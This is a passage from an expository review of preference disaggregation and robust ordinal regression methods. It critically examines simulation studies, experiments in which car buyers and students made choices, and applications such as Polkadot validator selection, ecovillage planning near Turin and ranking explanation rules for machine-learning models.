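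No other function can beat the average in this test, because the average puts every open pair in the order that most of the triangle supports, and the test draws its artificial tenants uniformly from that triangle. Among tenants who prefer F to E, however, the function with the largest minimum slope orders at least 10 of the 14 open pairs correctly, while the average orders at most 8. Simulations have the same bias whenever they draw decision makers from the distribution that the method under test uses, so it is worth checking how the researchers drew the hidden functions before trusting a comparison.

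Two larger studies are *Review and experimental comparison of ranking and choice procedures* (2022) and *Selection of a representative sorting model in a preference disaggregation setting* (2022). The sorting study treats accuracy and robustness as separate aims. A procedure is accurate if it recovers the simulated decision maker's hidden model and assignments, and robust if many of the compatible functions support its recommendation. Central functions help with accuracy, and the study proposes looking for procedures that compromise between the two aims. It covers only decision makers whose answers at least one function can reproduce perfectly, and leaves contradictory answers to later research.

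Across Wójcik's experiments, procedures based on stochastic results, such as acceptability indices, gave the most robust recommendations. This partly follows from how robustness was measured, because a procedure that follows the majority of compatible functions will score well on a measure of how many of them agree with it.

In Zhou and colleagues' comparison of loss functions, squaring the errors raised accuracy by up to about 2.8 percentage points on simulated data with correctly labelled examples. But on the university rankings and on simulated data from an additive rule, they could do about as well without squaring if they chose the Chebyshev centre, the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the set of solutions. So at least some of the benefit of squaring seems to come from choosing a single function that isn't an extreme solution. A statistical model that estimates the probability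 of each category, once tuned, was significantly more accurate than squared errors in 31 of 41 cases and less accurate in one.

### Expressiveness against robustness

Before choosing a function, the analyst has to choose a class of functions, and simulations can measure the advantages and disadvantages of each class. Kadziński and colleagues compared straight lines, functions with up to five pieces and general non-decreasing functions on randomly generated problems. They varied the number of alternatives, criteria and comparisons, the distribution of the scores and the placing of the breakpoints. *Preference Disaggregation*, Ghaderi's doctoral thesis, includes the study and lists the measures. Expressiveness is the share of random problems in which some function of the class reproduces all the comparisons, and a related measure is the largest margin with which it can do so. Robustness is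 the number of necessary preferences, counted with and without those that follow directly from the comparisons.

The flats example shows the conflict on a small scale. The questions about A and B, C and D, and L and M have eight possible sets of answers. A weighted sum can reproduce six of them, because it can't put both A ahead of B and L ahead of M. General non-decreasing functions can reproduce all eight, but after the tenant's two original judgements they settle only 5 pairs, compared with 14 for the weighted sum. Wójcik's experiments confirmed that more expressive models tend to give less robust results. He also found that models in which criteria interact can reproduce more sets of judgements than models in which a higher score may sometimes be worse.

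A high expressiveness score is not always an advantage. A class of functions that can reproduce random answers will also reproduce a real person's mistakes, so the analyst gets no warning like the one from the weighted sum when the tenant put L ahead of M.

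## Experiments in which people make the judgements

Real people may not have a value function, unlike an artificial tenant, which gets one from the researcher. Most experiments with real people have used students, but Dias, Oliveira and Sarabando interviewed 128 potential car buyers in Portugal face to face for *Choice-based preference disaggregation concerning vehicle technologies*.

The respondents were volunteers. More than half were under 30 and nearly two thirds were men, so they don't represent Portuguese car buyers in general. In each of 14 questions, respondents picked the car they liked best from three, which were described by purchase price, range, fuel cost per 100 km and CO₂ emissions. Each pick gives two holistic statements, because the chosen car is preferred to both of the others, so each respondent supplied 28.

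Four of the questions included a car that another car in the same question dominated. Someone answering at random would have an 80% chance of picking at least one of these dominated cars. Eight respondents (6.3%) did so, and Dias and colleagues excluded them because they might have answered at random or misunderstood which scores were better. If all eight answered at random, we would expect about two of the remaining 120 to have done so too.

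For comparison, they quote rates of 5.0% and 10.8% for two of the student experiments described below, and 9.0% to 17.9% for a 2014 study by Vetschera and colleagues. The tasks differed a lot, so these figures are only a rough guide to how often people violate dominance.

### People who contradict themselves

An additive value function reproduced all 28 statements for 43 of the 120 respondents, or 35.8%. Most of the others had directly contradicted themselves, choosing one car over another in one question and reversing the order in a later one. The commonest reversal, which 15% of respondents made, involved cars X and Y:

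| Car | Price | Range | Fuel per 100 km | CO₂ per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | €27,000 | 1,000 km | €4 | 150 g |
| Y | €24,000 | 1,300 km | €6 | 120 g |
| Third car in question 7 | €35,000 | 400 km | €6 | 100 g |
| Third car in question 11 | €27,000 | 200 km | €6 | 50 g |

These respondents chose X in question 7 and Y in question 11. Dias and colleagues suggest that X looked cheap beside the €35,000 car in question 7, whereas no car in question 11 cost more than X. Reluctance to pick the most expensive car on offer could also explain most of the other reversals.

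No rule that scores each car separately can reproduce such a reversal, because it ranks X and Y in the same order whatever the third car is. Only nine respondents (7.5%) gave answers that an additive function failed to fit for some other reason, such as an interaction between criteria. The interviews are therefore stronger evidence against people having a fixed ranking than against that ranking being additive. But the test of additivity was easier to pass, because the value functions didn't have to be linear. Dias and colleagues don't report how often such flexible functions would fit random answers.

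Even a fairly consistent person can fail a test like this. The questionnaire reuses 14 cars, and 12 pairs in which neither car dominates the other appear in two different questions. If people had a 7% chance of reversing their judgement on each of these pairs, more than half of the people would contradict themselves at least once, which is about the proportion who did.

Analysts using robust ordinal regression normally ask about each pair only once. They would have seen far fewer contradictions from these respondents, but the answers would have been no more reliable. The compatible set would have excluded some weights because of a judgement that the respondent would have reversed a few questions later.

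Dias and colleagues describe the errors of the fitted functions as small. The average total is only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this mostly reflects the small margin, 0.001, by which they require the preferred car to lead. If a respondent says both that X is better than Y and that Y is better than X, the program can give the two cars equal values, with an error of 0.001 per statement, or 0.002 in total. The total was exactly 0.002 for 40 respondents. With a margin of 0.05, as in Siskos's worked example, the same reversal would produce a total error of 0.1.

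### Predicting a later ranking

After the 14 choices, the interviewers elicited each respondent's values and weights directly. For each criterion they asked three questions about which score lies halfway in value between two others, then three trade-off questions to determine the weights. The respondent saw the resulting values and ranking for six cars based on models on the market: two electric cars, a hybrid, a plug-in hybrid, a petrol car and a diesel. Anyone who disagreed with the ranking could change it. Dias and colleagues took the final ranking as a good approximation to the respondent's real preferences and checked whether the functions inferred from the 14 choices predicted it.

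The functions rarely got the whole order right, and the first solution of the linear program did so for three of the 120 respondents. Ordering all six cars correctly is hard, since a random guess has a 1 in 720 chance of being right, so the study also measured how far off the functions were. Whenever a function put two cars in the wrong order, the difference in their values counted as an error. The average error over the 15 pairs was 0.097. When the analysts instead picked the function with the largest minimum slope from those that fitted the choices equally well, the average error fell to 0.044.

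This rule ordered the open pairs worse than chance on the flats, where it was compared with the average of the compatible set. Here it was compared with whatever solution the software returned, which was often extreme. The gap between a respondent's highest and lowest weights averaged 0.59 before the analysts applied the rule and 0.33 afterwards. The result is good evidence that extreme solutions predict badly, but it doesn't show whether this rule would beat the average.

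Some of the improvement may also come from how the study measured error. More even weights tend to bring the cars' total values closer together, so each wrongly ordered pair adds less to the error. The number of respondents whose whole ranking came out right stayed at three.

Restricting the shape of the curves mattered less. Dias and colleagues also required every marginal value function to be a straight line, a curve that bends in only one direction, or an S-shaped curve. This worsened the fit to the 14 choices for only one respondent. It slightly reduced the prediction error of the first solution, from 0.097 to 0.085, but made no difference once the analysts also maximised the minimum slope.

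How much these errors matter depends on how far one trusts the final ranking, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The respondents didn't have to buy a car. The ranking also started out as the output of an additive value function, so a respondent who accepted what was on the screen would appear to have additive preferences. To save time, the interviewers let respondents correct the final order instead of going back through their answers. Dias and colleagues mention a 1990 study by Keeney and colleagues in which a two-day elicitation often gave results that didn't match the participants' initial intuitions. It isn't obvious whether an analyst should believe the elicited results or the intuitions.

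The order of the tasks is another difficulty. The 14 choices always came first, and the second task made people think hard about trade-offs. If this changed someone's preferences, a function that described the choices perfectly would still get the ranking wrong. *MCDM methods* (2022), a review of practical difficulties with multiple criteria methods, argues that judging how accurately a method models human decision-making requires a benchmark decision. It's hard to see what that benchmark would be for a personal preference.

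### Testing the weighted sum

The car study allowed curved value functions. *Can a linear value function explain choices?* (Korhonen, Silvennoinen and colleagues, 2012) tested the stricter assumption of a weighted sum. In the experiment, 144 second-year students at the Helsinki School of Economics chose between pairs of options for a study programme, described by only two criteria.

With two criteria, only one weight is free, and each choice implies that it is above or below some threshold. One mistake on a pair whose threshold is close to the person's own weight can therefore make the choices inconsistent.

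Few of the students were fully consistent with a weighted sum, but most became so after Korhonen and colleagues removed 10% of the answers. The researchers chose which answers to remove in order to restore consistency, so some improvement was inevitable. Rescaling the scores did not change how consistent the choices were.

A weighted sum predicted the students' choices quite well, even for students whose answers pointed to a curved function. A weighted sum can therefore give useful predictions without correctly describing someone's preferences. Robust ordinal regression needs more than useful predictions, because if the real function is curved, all the compatible weighted sums may agree on a wrong conclusion.

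### Do the criteria interact?

Beccacece, Borgonovo and colleagues (2013), in *Elicitation of Multiattribute Value Functions through High Dimensional Model Representations*, didn't assume additivity. They had 65 students at Bocconi University in Milan choose between a monthly phone package and a sum of money. The packages differed in the number of minutes and text messages, and in whether they included unlimited calls to one special number. A computer raised and lowered the sum until it found what the package was worth to the student, to within €5, and repeated this for 26 packages. Each student had a one in ten chance that one of the choices would count for real money.

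The final analysis included 52 students. The software had stopped seven others who kept clicking on the same option, and the researchers had removed six more for inconsistent answers. When questions were repeated, the remaining students gave the same answer 91.3% of the time. The exclusions raised this figure slightly. Three of the excluded students had repeated only 40% to 50% of their choices, and including them would lower the figure to about 89%.

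The analysis divides the variation in value between packages into a part due to minutes, a part due to messages and a remainder due only to their combination. If preferences are additive, the remainder is zero. For the students' average valuations, it was 9% without the special number and 15% with it. The increase makes sense because unlimited calls to one number partly replace ordinary minutes. This case gives some support to analysts who attribute failures of additivity to a poor choice of criteria.

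The interactions were statistically significant for individual students, and Beccacece and colleagues call the individual functions highly non-additive. This may be too strong, because random errors can look like interactions when the method fits a surface through each student's valuations. When students valued four of the packages again, the standard deviation of the change was about €8.6, which implies a typical error of about €6 in a single valuation, while the average values of the 26 packages range only from €14 to €38. Averaging over 52 students removes most of the random error, but it would also cancel out genuine interactions that differ from student to student, so the data can't fully separate genuine interactions from error.

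Random error probably also explains some of the cases in which students put a lower value on a package that was better on one criterion and equal on the others. More than 30% of the students did this in eleven comparisons, and 42% did it when the minutes rose from 1,200 to 1,500. They valued the two packages at different moments, so this is a much milder failure than picking a dominated car from a list of three. Someone who has no use for the extra minutes will value the larger package lower nearly half the time through random error alone.

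For a few pairs, however, students gave the better package a lower value more consistently than chance would explain. According to Bocconi University's own account of the experiment, students couldn't properly assess packages far larger than their ideal one. Analysts would therefore do well to choose reference alternatives from the range that the decision maker knows.

### Question order and response times

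Ciomek and colleagues tested their rules for choosing questions on 101 students at Poznań University of Technology. The students answered pairwise questions to rank ten phone packages on four criteria, and the rules that had worked well in simulations also worked well with them. The experiment compared the rules on how robust the recommended rankings were and how long the students took. Neither measure shows whether the students agreed with the ranking. A well-chosen question shrinks the compatible set quickly even if the answer is wrong.

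*Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* tests how well a Bayesian model predicts people's choices. Thirty students at Xi'an Jiaotong University compared 30 pairs of real phone contracts on six criteria while an eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each criterion. The researchers fitted the model to part of each student's answers and tested it on six held-back comparisons, repeating this for 20 random splits. The model predicted about 71% of the held-back answers using the comparisons alone, and 82% when it also used response times and looking times.

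The 82% comes from the best of nine versions of the model, so it probably overstates the model's accuracy a little. But all three versions that used both kinds of timing scored above 80%, whereas some that used only one kind gained almost nothing. Even the 71% is well above the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Each pair came up only once, so we can't tell how many of the wrong predictions were due to the students' inconsistency.

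The paper's interpretation of the timings is less convincing. It reports that students took longer when two contracts were close in value, but the values come from a model that assumed this relationship.

The looking times are ambiguous too. In the model, people look longer at a criterion when the two contracts differ little in value on it, but in the discussion of the results, a long look is a sign that the criterion is important. The students looked longest at the monthly fee (4.4 seconds on average) and least at the initial deposit (1.4 seconds), which fits the second interpretation better. The gain in prediction is useful under either interpretation, but an analyst can't infer from it what a long look means for a particular person.

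### Are holistic statements more reliable than direct weights?

One problem with directly stated weights is *splitting bias*, in which a criterion gets more weight in total when the analyst divides it into parts. If an analyst replaced "space" with "living room" and "bedrooms", the tenant would tend to give the two together more weight than space had before, although the flats hadn't changed. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* lists two studies of this effect in its review of experiments. Weber and colleagues tested it in 1988 on 256 business students in Aachen, who were evaluating future jobs. In 2008, Hämäläinen and Alaja examined whether instructions and training could reduce it among people weighing up the regulation of a lake and river system.

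People also tend to adjust their weights too little when the range of scores changes, which von Nitzsch and Weber studied in 1993. A buyer who thinks of weights as general statements about importance has no reason to change them when a more expensive sports car is added to the list.

Different direct methods give different weights. *Comparison of Different Versions of AHP in Assessing Criteria Weights* (Poyhonen and Hamalainen, 1996) notes that methods based on ratios between weights had given diverging results in earlier research. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997) followed up with an Internet experiment, reported in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, in which each participant applied five such methods to a decision problem they had created. All five methods can follow the same theory of value, so a perfectly consistent person would give the same weights each time.

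It's also unclear how people would use weights if they had them. In *How do people aggregate value?*, Ahonen-Jonnarth, Andersson and Bökman told participants how important each criterion was and how good each alternative was on it. They identified three ways of combining this information: going through the criteria in order of importance, multiplying, and a mixture of multiplying and adding, which is the only one that resembles a weighted sum.

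Holistic statements have biases too, so none of this shows that they are better. For example, the car buyers' choices depended on a third car that they didn't want. Splitting could also affect overall judgements. If an advertisement lists the living room and the bedrooms on separate lines, readers may pay more attention to space when they compare whole flats. None of the experiments with holistic statements described here tested for this.

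A few studies have asked people to judge both criteria and alternatives. In an experiment reported in *A careful look at the importance of criteria and weights* (2013), participants said which of two criteria was more important and also compared alternatives, and the researchers estimated weights from the comparisons. In *Judgments of importance revisited* (2019), Pajala, Korhonen and Wallenius still described the connection between importance and weights as unclear. They called it a "surprisingly common assumption" that a more important criterion has a larger weight.

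Portuguese car buyers showed a similar mismatch between choices and stated priorities. Driving range influenced the choices of 120 respondents more than a similar group's answers had suggested in an earlier survey about which criteria mattered to them. But questions about importance are ambiguous unless they say how much each criterion varies, so the two groups may only have been answering different questions.

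*Road to robust prediction of choices in deterministic MCDM* (Pajala, Korhonen and Wallenius, 2017) comes closest to a direct comparison. Students made 20 choices between pairs of student flats, described by size, rent, travel time to the university and travel time to a place of their choice, such as where they practised a hobby. The researchers inferred one set of weights from the first ten choices and obtained another with the analytic hierarchy process. They then predicted the last ten choices with each set, and also with equal weights, logistic regression and a rule that considers one criterion after another.

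The inferred weights had the highest success rate, but Pajala and colleagues list them together with the weights from the analytic hierarchy process as the best methods, which suggests that the gap was small. They also found that the probability of a correct prediction differed by 0.1 between students whose choices fitted a weighted sum and students whose choices didn't. They call this difference slight, although 0.1 is a fair amount when guessing is right half the time.

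The comparison also favours the inferred weights because it tests them on more choices of the same kind. If a student looks mainly at the rent when comparing two flats, the habit will show up in both sets of ten choices, and predicting it will count as accuracy. The analytic hierarchy process, which uses questions about importance, is also a fairly weak method to compare against, and a method based on trade-off questions would have been a harder test.

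In the Portuguese interviews, the same people made holistic choices and then answered trade-off questions. The study treats the trade-off answers as the standard and measures how well the holistic choices predict a ranking built from them. The other study does the reverse, measuring how well direct weights predict holistic choices. Neither study shows which kind of answer comes closer to what people want. That would require testing both against something else, such as how happy tenants are with their flats a year later.

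### Mental effort

There is even less evidence on effort. Ciomek and colleagues warn that direct elicitation can put an excessive burden on the decision maker, and *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* calls holistic judgements less demanding. Neither experiment included people who stated weights directly, so neither could test these claims. Dias and colleagues didn't ask their respondents about effort or comfort, but recommend that later studies do.

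Other researchers have compared effort within each approach. In 1994, Hobbs and Meier asked 12 employees of the electricity company Seattle City Light to try several methods, including direct weights and trade-offs, and looked at how easy they were to use. A more recent trial with users of the Polkadot blockchain measured the effort of answering holistic questions. None of these studies gave the same people both kinds of question and measured the effort each took.

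The available figures don't suggest that overall judgements save much time or effort. The students in Xi'an took 29 seconds on average to compare two phone contracts, so 30 comparisons took about 14 minutes. In the Portuguese interviews, the direct elicitation needed 15 questions for four criteria, and the holistic part had 14. A trade-off question is probably harder than a choice among three cars, but the 15 direct questions produced a complete value function, whereas many functions still fitted equally well after the 14 choices.

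Some holistic judgements were clearly easy. The fastest answer in Xi'an took one second, which isn't long enough to read twelve figures, and two of the 30 students seemed to decide almost entirely on price. Answers like these are easy because the student leaves out most of the criteria, and the inferred weights will reflect that shortcut even if the student would have rejected it after more thought.

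## Applications to actual decisions

Few people in these experiments faced the consequences of the option they chose. In an application, the judgements come from someone who has a decision to make, and one can check afterwards whether anyone acted on the result. Some of the best-known worked examples don't fit this description. For example, the farm tool company and its chief executive are fictitious, and the Belgian road study used a formula instead of a decision maker.

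### Choosing validators on Polkadot

Polkadot is a blockchain, a record of transactions that many independent computers maintain together. The operators of these computers are called validators, and about 30,000 nominators help choose them. Each nominator puts up money, known as stake, and lists up to 16 of roughly 1,500 candidates. An election algorithm then combines the lists. Nominators share the rewards their validators earn, but can lose some or all of their stake if a validator misbehaves.

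In *Validator selection*, Gehrlein (2020) considered the process of choosing validators too cumbersome. Data on validators kept growing, and many nominators either didn't take part or avoided spending much time on it. In *An active preference learning approach to aid the selection of validators*, Gehrlein, Miebs and colleagues (2023) developed a tool to help them. The nominator compares validators two at a time, and the tool infers an additive value function from these comparisons and uses it to rank all the candidates.

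The program chooses its next question by simulating both possible answers to each candidate question. For each answer, it draws a sample of compatible value functions, ranks the validators with each one and finds the two rankings that disagree most. It then asks the question expected to reduce this disagreement most. The goal is therefore a stable ranking, not simply a small set of compatible value functions.

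In the trial, 115 nominators tested the tool. *From Validator Selection to Portfolio Collection Optimization in Proof-of-Stake Blockchains* (Gehrlein, Miebs and colleagues, 2026) reports that choosing with the tool took less mental effort than choosing unaided, reflected the nominators' preferences more accurately, and led to better staking performance. This is better evidence than most case reports offer, because the participants faced this decision in real life and the trial compared the tool with what they would otherwise have done. Staking performance also provides a check that does not depend on the value function.

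That check has a weakness, though, because yearly return is one of the five criteria on which nominators compare validators, at least in the 2026 version of the tool. A tool that only drew attention to returns could improve staking performance even if it misread nominators' preferences. The finding about effort is also narrower than it may seem, because stating weights would also have saved nominators from searching through a very long list.

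In *Validators selection*, a later application for a grant to build a public version, Miebs expected nominators to answer only around six questions. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* also describes low numbers of comparisons as typical of applications. Six two-option answers can combine in only 64 ways, which is very little information for ordering 1,500 validators. However, a nominator needs only the top 16, so most of that order doesn't matter.

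Nominators would still benefit from knowing which parts of the ranking follow from their answers. For the public version, Web3 Foundation's *RFP* specifies a ranking and a measure of the model's quality, but not necessary preferences. A nominator could see that the model's results were still uncertain, but not whether the uncertainty affected the validators at the top of the list.

The developers had asked Polkadot's treasury for 242 DOT, the network's currency, to fund the trial. In that request, published as Polkassembly's *Proposal*, they reported that participants liked the algorithm "a lot". The Web3 Foundation, which funds work on Polkadot, later invited proposals to build the software, with a provisional budget of $9,000 for six weeks' work. Miebs, who had taken part in the research, applied to do the work.

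The trial led to a plan for a working product. But the people who wanted to build it were largely those who had developed the method, and a funding call is not evidence that nominators use the product. In 2026 Gehrlein and colleagues still wrote that nominators receive little formal support, which suggests that such tools had not become routine in nominating.

### Five nominators with several accounts

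Many nominators spread their money over several accounts to reduce risk. They must then choose which validators to list in each account, knowing that the election will assign each account at most one. The 2026 study extended the tool to this problem and tested it in March and April of that year with five nominators, four of whom had been staking on Polkadot for more than three years.

The nominators first compared pairs of validators, as before. Because only the best validators would end up in a portfolio, Gehrlein and colleagues changed the rule for choosing questions so that disagreements near the top of the ranking counted more. In simulations, the new rule produced better portfolios than the old one in 65% of cases.

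The program then searched for portfolios that offered the best available combinations of expected value and diversification. The nominator saw one from the middle of the range and chose whether to move towards higher value or more diversification. Each choice halved the remaining range, so six steps would be enough for 64 portfolios.

All five nominators found the pairwise comparisons easy or very easy, but four found it difficult to adjust the portfolio. The first result supports the claim that people can readily compare whole alternatives, but the second suggests that this depends on the alternatives. Two validators differ on five figures, whereas two portfolios may differ in a dozen validators spread over several accounts, and the nominator also has to think about chance.

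The nominators rated the recommended portfolio at 5.4 out of 7 on average, and three of the five said they would follow the recommendation. One of the other two gave it 6 out of 7 but wanted more than ten validators in each account instead of the recommended three or four. This nominator sometimes didn't check the account for several weeks and wanted to be sure of receiving rewards in the meantime. One participant pointed out that the model left out a key factor, whether they personally knew the validator's operator.

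That is a missing criterion of the kind described earlier. It came up because the researchers asked for comments, and further comparisons of the five figures would not have revealed it. An analyst may learn more about whether the model is suitable from one such remark than from ten more pairwise answers.

One participant also shared their existing portfolio. Its average value was 0.63 under the value function inferred from their answers, clearly below that of the portfolios the program had found. This is weak evidence that the program chose better. It had searched for portfolios with high values under that same function, so a portfolio put together in any other way was likely to score lower. If the participant had chosen some validators because they trusted the operators, those choices would have lowered the score.

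Gehrlein and colleagues call their results indicative, since five people are too few for statistical conclusions. The participants also reported only what they intended to do. Checking their nominations a month later would have shown whether the three who said they would follow the recommendation did so.

### Planning an ecovillage near Turin

Barbati, Greco and Lami (2024), in *The Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression method and its application*, helped the president of a cooperative decide which of ten facilities to build in a planned ecovillage, where to put them and when to open them. The cooperative had bought a stone settlement, abandoned in the 1950s, in the mountains about an hour from Turin. It wanted to turn the buildings into the House of the Sun, an ecovillage with space for residents, volunteers and tourists.

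The criteria were environmental, social, economic and cultural. An expert scored each facility on all four criteria at each of two possible locations, and the president agreed with the scores. The analysts then generated 20 plans by trying different weights, budgets and assumptions, and showed the president eight of them. Plans 1 to 4 assumed a budget of €100,000 a year, and plans 5 to 8 assumed €50,000.

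The president ranked each group with the deck-of-cards method. He then placed seven blank cards between the groups, because none of the cheaper plans included anywhere to stay. The analysts looked for the value function that came closest to the values implied by the cards:

| Plan, in the president's order | Blank cards below it | Value implied by the cards | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
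| 2 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Barbati and colleagues expected the criteria to interact strongly, so they used a Choquet integral. Their version is a weighted sum plus a term for each pair of criteria, based on the lower of the two scores. They also added a fifth item for plans in which the guest kitchen and dining room work together.

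In the function fitted to all eight plans, every interaction term was zero. Economic aspects had a weight of 0.46, environmental aspects 0.31 and the kitchen and dining room 0.24. Social and cultural aspects had no weight, although the project's philosophy was that all four criteria belong together. The zeros are poor evidence of the president's priorities, since other functions might fit almost as well. Because the method fits a single function, it doesn't produce a necessary ranking that could show which conclusions depend on the choice of function.

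The fitted function also reverses the president's order for three pairs of plans, including the top two. The published tables suggest that a data error caused the reversal of the top two. Plan 2 scored above 0.76, the most a plan could score without the credit for the kitchen and dining room, so it must have received that credit. But its dining room opens a year after its kitchen. Plan 6 has the same one-year gap at the same locations, and its total of 0.11 is too low to include the credit. If plan 2 had been treated like plan 6, it would have scored 0.72 with these weights, and the president's favourite would have come first.

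The reversal of plans 3 and 4 has a different cause. They are identical except for the recreation room, which plan 3 puts in a new pavilion and plan 4 puts in the Upper Borough, near the other facilities. The president preferred plan 4 because it was more convenient for guests. But the pavilion has the higher economic score, and the fitted function gives that criterion the most weight. Distance between facilities was not one of the criteria, so the function could not directly represent his reason.

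The function could not represent his reason for the seven cards either. As the formula is written, a facility starts to contribute the year after it opens, and the calculation stops in the third year. All the accommodation in plans 1 to 4 opens in the third year, so it adds nothing to any criterion. The function still puts these plans well ahead, but only because their larger budget lets other facilities open earlier.

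The analysts used the fitted functions to generate eight more plans, two of which were duplicates. The president liked one best but objected that the recreation room, again in the pavilion, was too far away. He also wanted at least two facilities in each renovated building. The analysts turned his comments into constraints and produced three more plans. He chose the second but still wanted to move the woodworking room.

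The plan the president chose is the same as one from the previous round, except that the recreation room has moved out of the pavilion. Both plans came from the same fitted weights, so the last improvement was due entirely to what he said in his own words. The value function was useful mainly for generating concrete plans for him to criticise.

When Barbati and colleagues published the study, construction had not started. The president was using the results to discuss financing with banks and the final design with architects. He said the process had helped him see which facilities were most urgent, how they could support one another and which values guided his choices.

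In this case, someone with a complicated planning problem was able to rank eight plans with cards, give his reasons and continue for three rounds, but that doesn't show that he ended up with a better plan than he would have had otherwise. He might have learned the same things from three long meetings with an architect, and nobody planned a second village that way for comparison. Even if the ecovillage were built and thrived, that wouldn't settle the question, because its success would depend on much besides the plan.

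### Ranking explanations for simulated users

*PREF-XAI* deals with a practical problem, but its decision makers are simulated. When a machine-learning model classifies a loan applicant or a tissue sample, many rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then this class" may explain the result. Greco and colleagues want to show each user the rules that user would find most helpful. The user ranks a few rules, and the program infers from the ranking how much weight the user gives to the features a rule mentions, how many cases it covers, how strongly its conditions support the prediction, and how short it is.

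The example in the paper uses data on breast tumours. Its tables list fifteen rules that explain why the model classified one sample as benign, and the simulated user ranks ten of them. The function with the largest margin then puts all fifteen almost in the right order. The user's ranking doesn't cover 60 of the 105 pairs of rules, and the function orders 57 of these correctly.

The weights are much less accurate. The simulated user cares most about short rules and hardly at all about how strongly the conditions support the prediction. The inferred function gives length a weight of zero and strength of support a weight of 0.18, the third highest. Twelve of the fifteen rules have the same length, so the ranking contains little information about that criterion. Greco and colleagues note that strength of support often goes together with the number of cases covered, which this user does care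 about, so weight on one can substitute for weight on the other. A real user could therefore receive a very good list of rules but a misleading description of their preferences.

Greco and colleagues' main experiments used two datasets on customers leaving a bank or a telephone company and one on home loans. They compared the largest-margin function with the average of 10,000 weight vectors sampled by hit-and-run. The average generally recovered both the ranking and the weights slightly better, but only some of the differences were statistically significant. The test also favored the average, because the researchers drew each simulated user's weights independently from the same range and then rescaled them, which rarely produced a user who cared about only one or two criteria.

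Greco and colleagues consider the largest-margin function better than the average weights for discovering new rules. On average, it placed 1.7, 5.4 and 3.5 unfamiliar rules above the user's favourite in the three datasets, compared with 1.3, 4.6 and 3.0 for the average weights. But this measure counts every such rule, whether or not the user would like it, so a function that ranks rules less accurately could score higher by putting the wrong ones at the top.

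They also tried showing every rule that came first under at least one sampled function. This method is the closest in spirit to robust ordinal regression, since it keeps all the rules that might be the user's favourite. It matched the user's true top five much less well than the other two methods, but the comparison is partly unfair because it can show fewer than five rules. If only two rules ever come first, its overlap with a list of five cannot exceed 40%.

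Longer rankings gave better results, and Greco and colleagues recommend asking users to rank between 7 and 12 rules as a compromise between accuracy and effort. The simulations support only the accuracy part of this advice, since a simulated user can rank 50 rules as easily as five. The ecovillage's president did rank eight plans, but he ranked them in two groups of four and had a practical reason to make the effort, since he was planning a real village.
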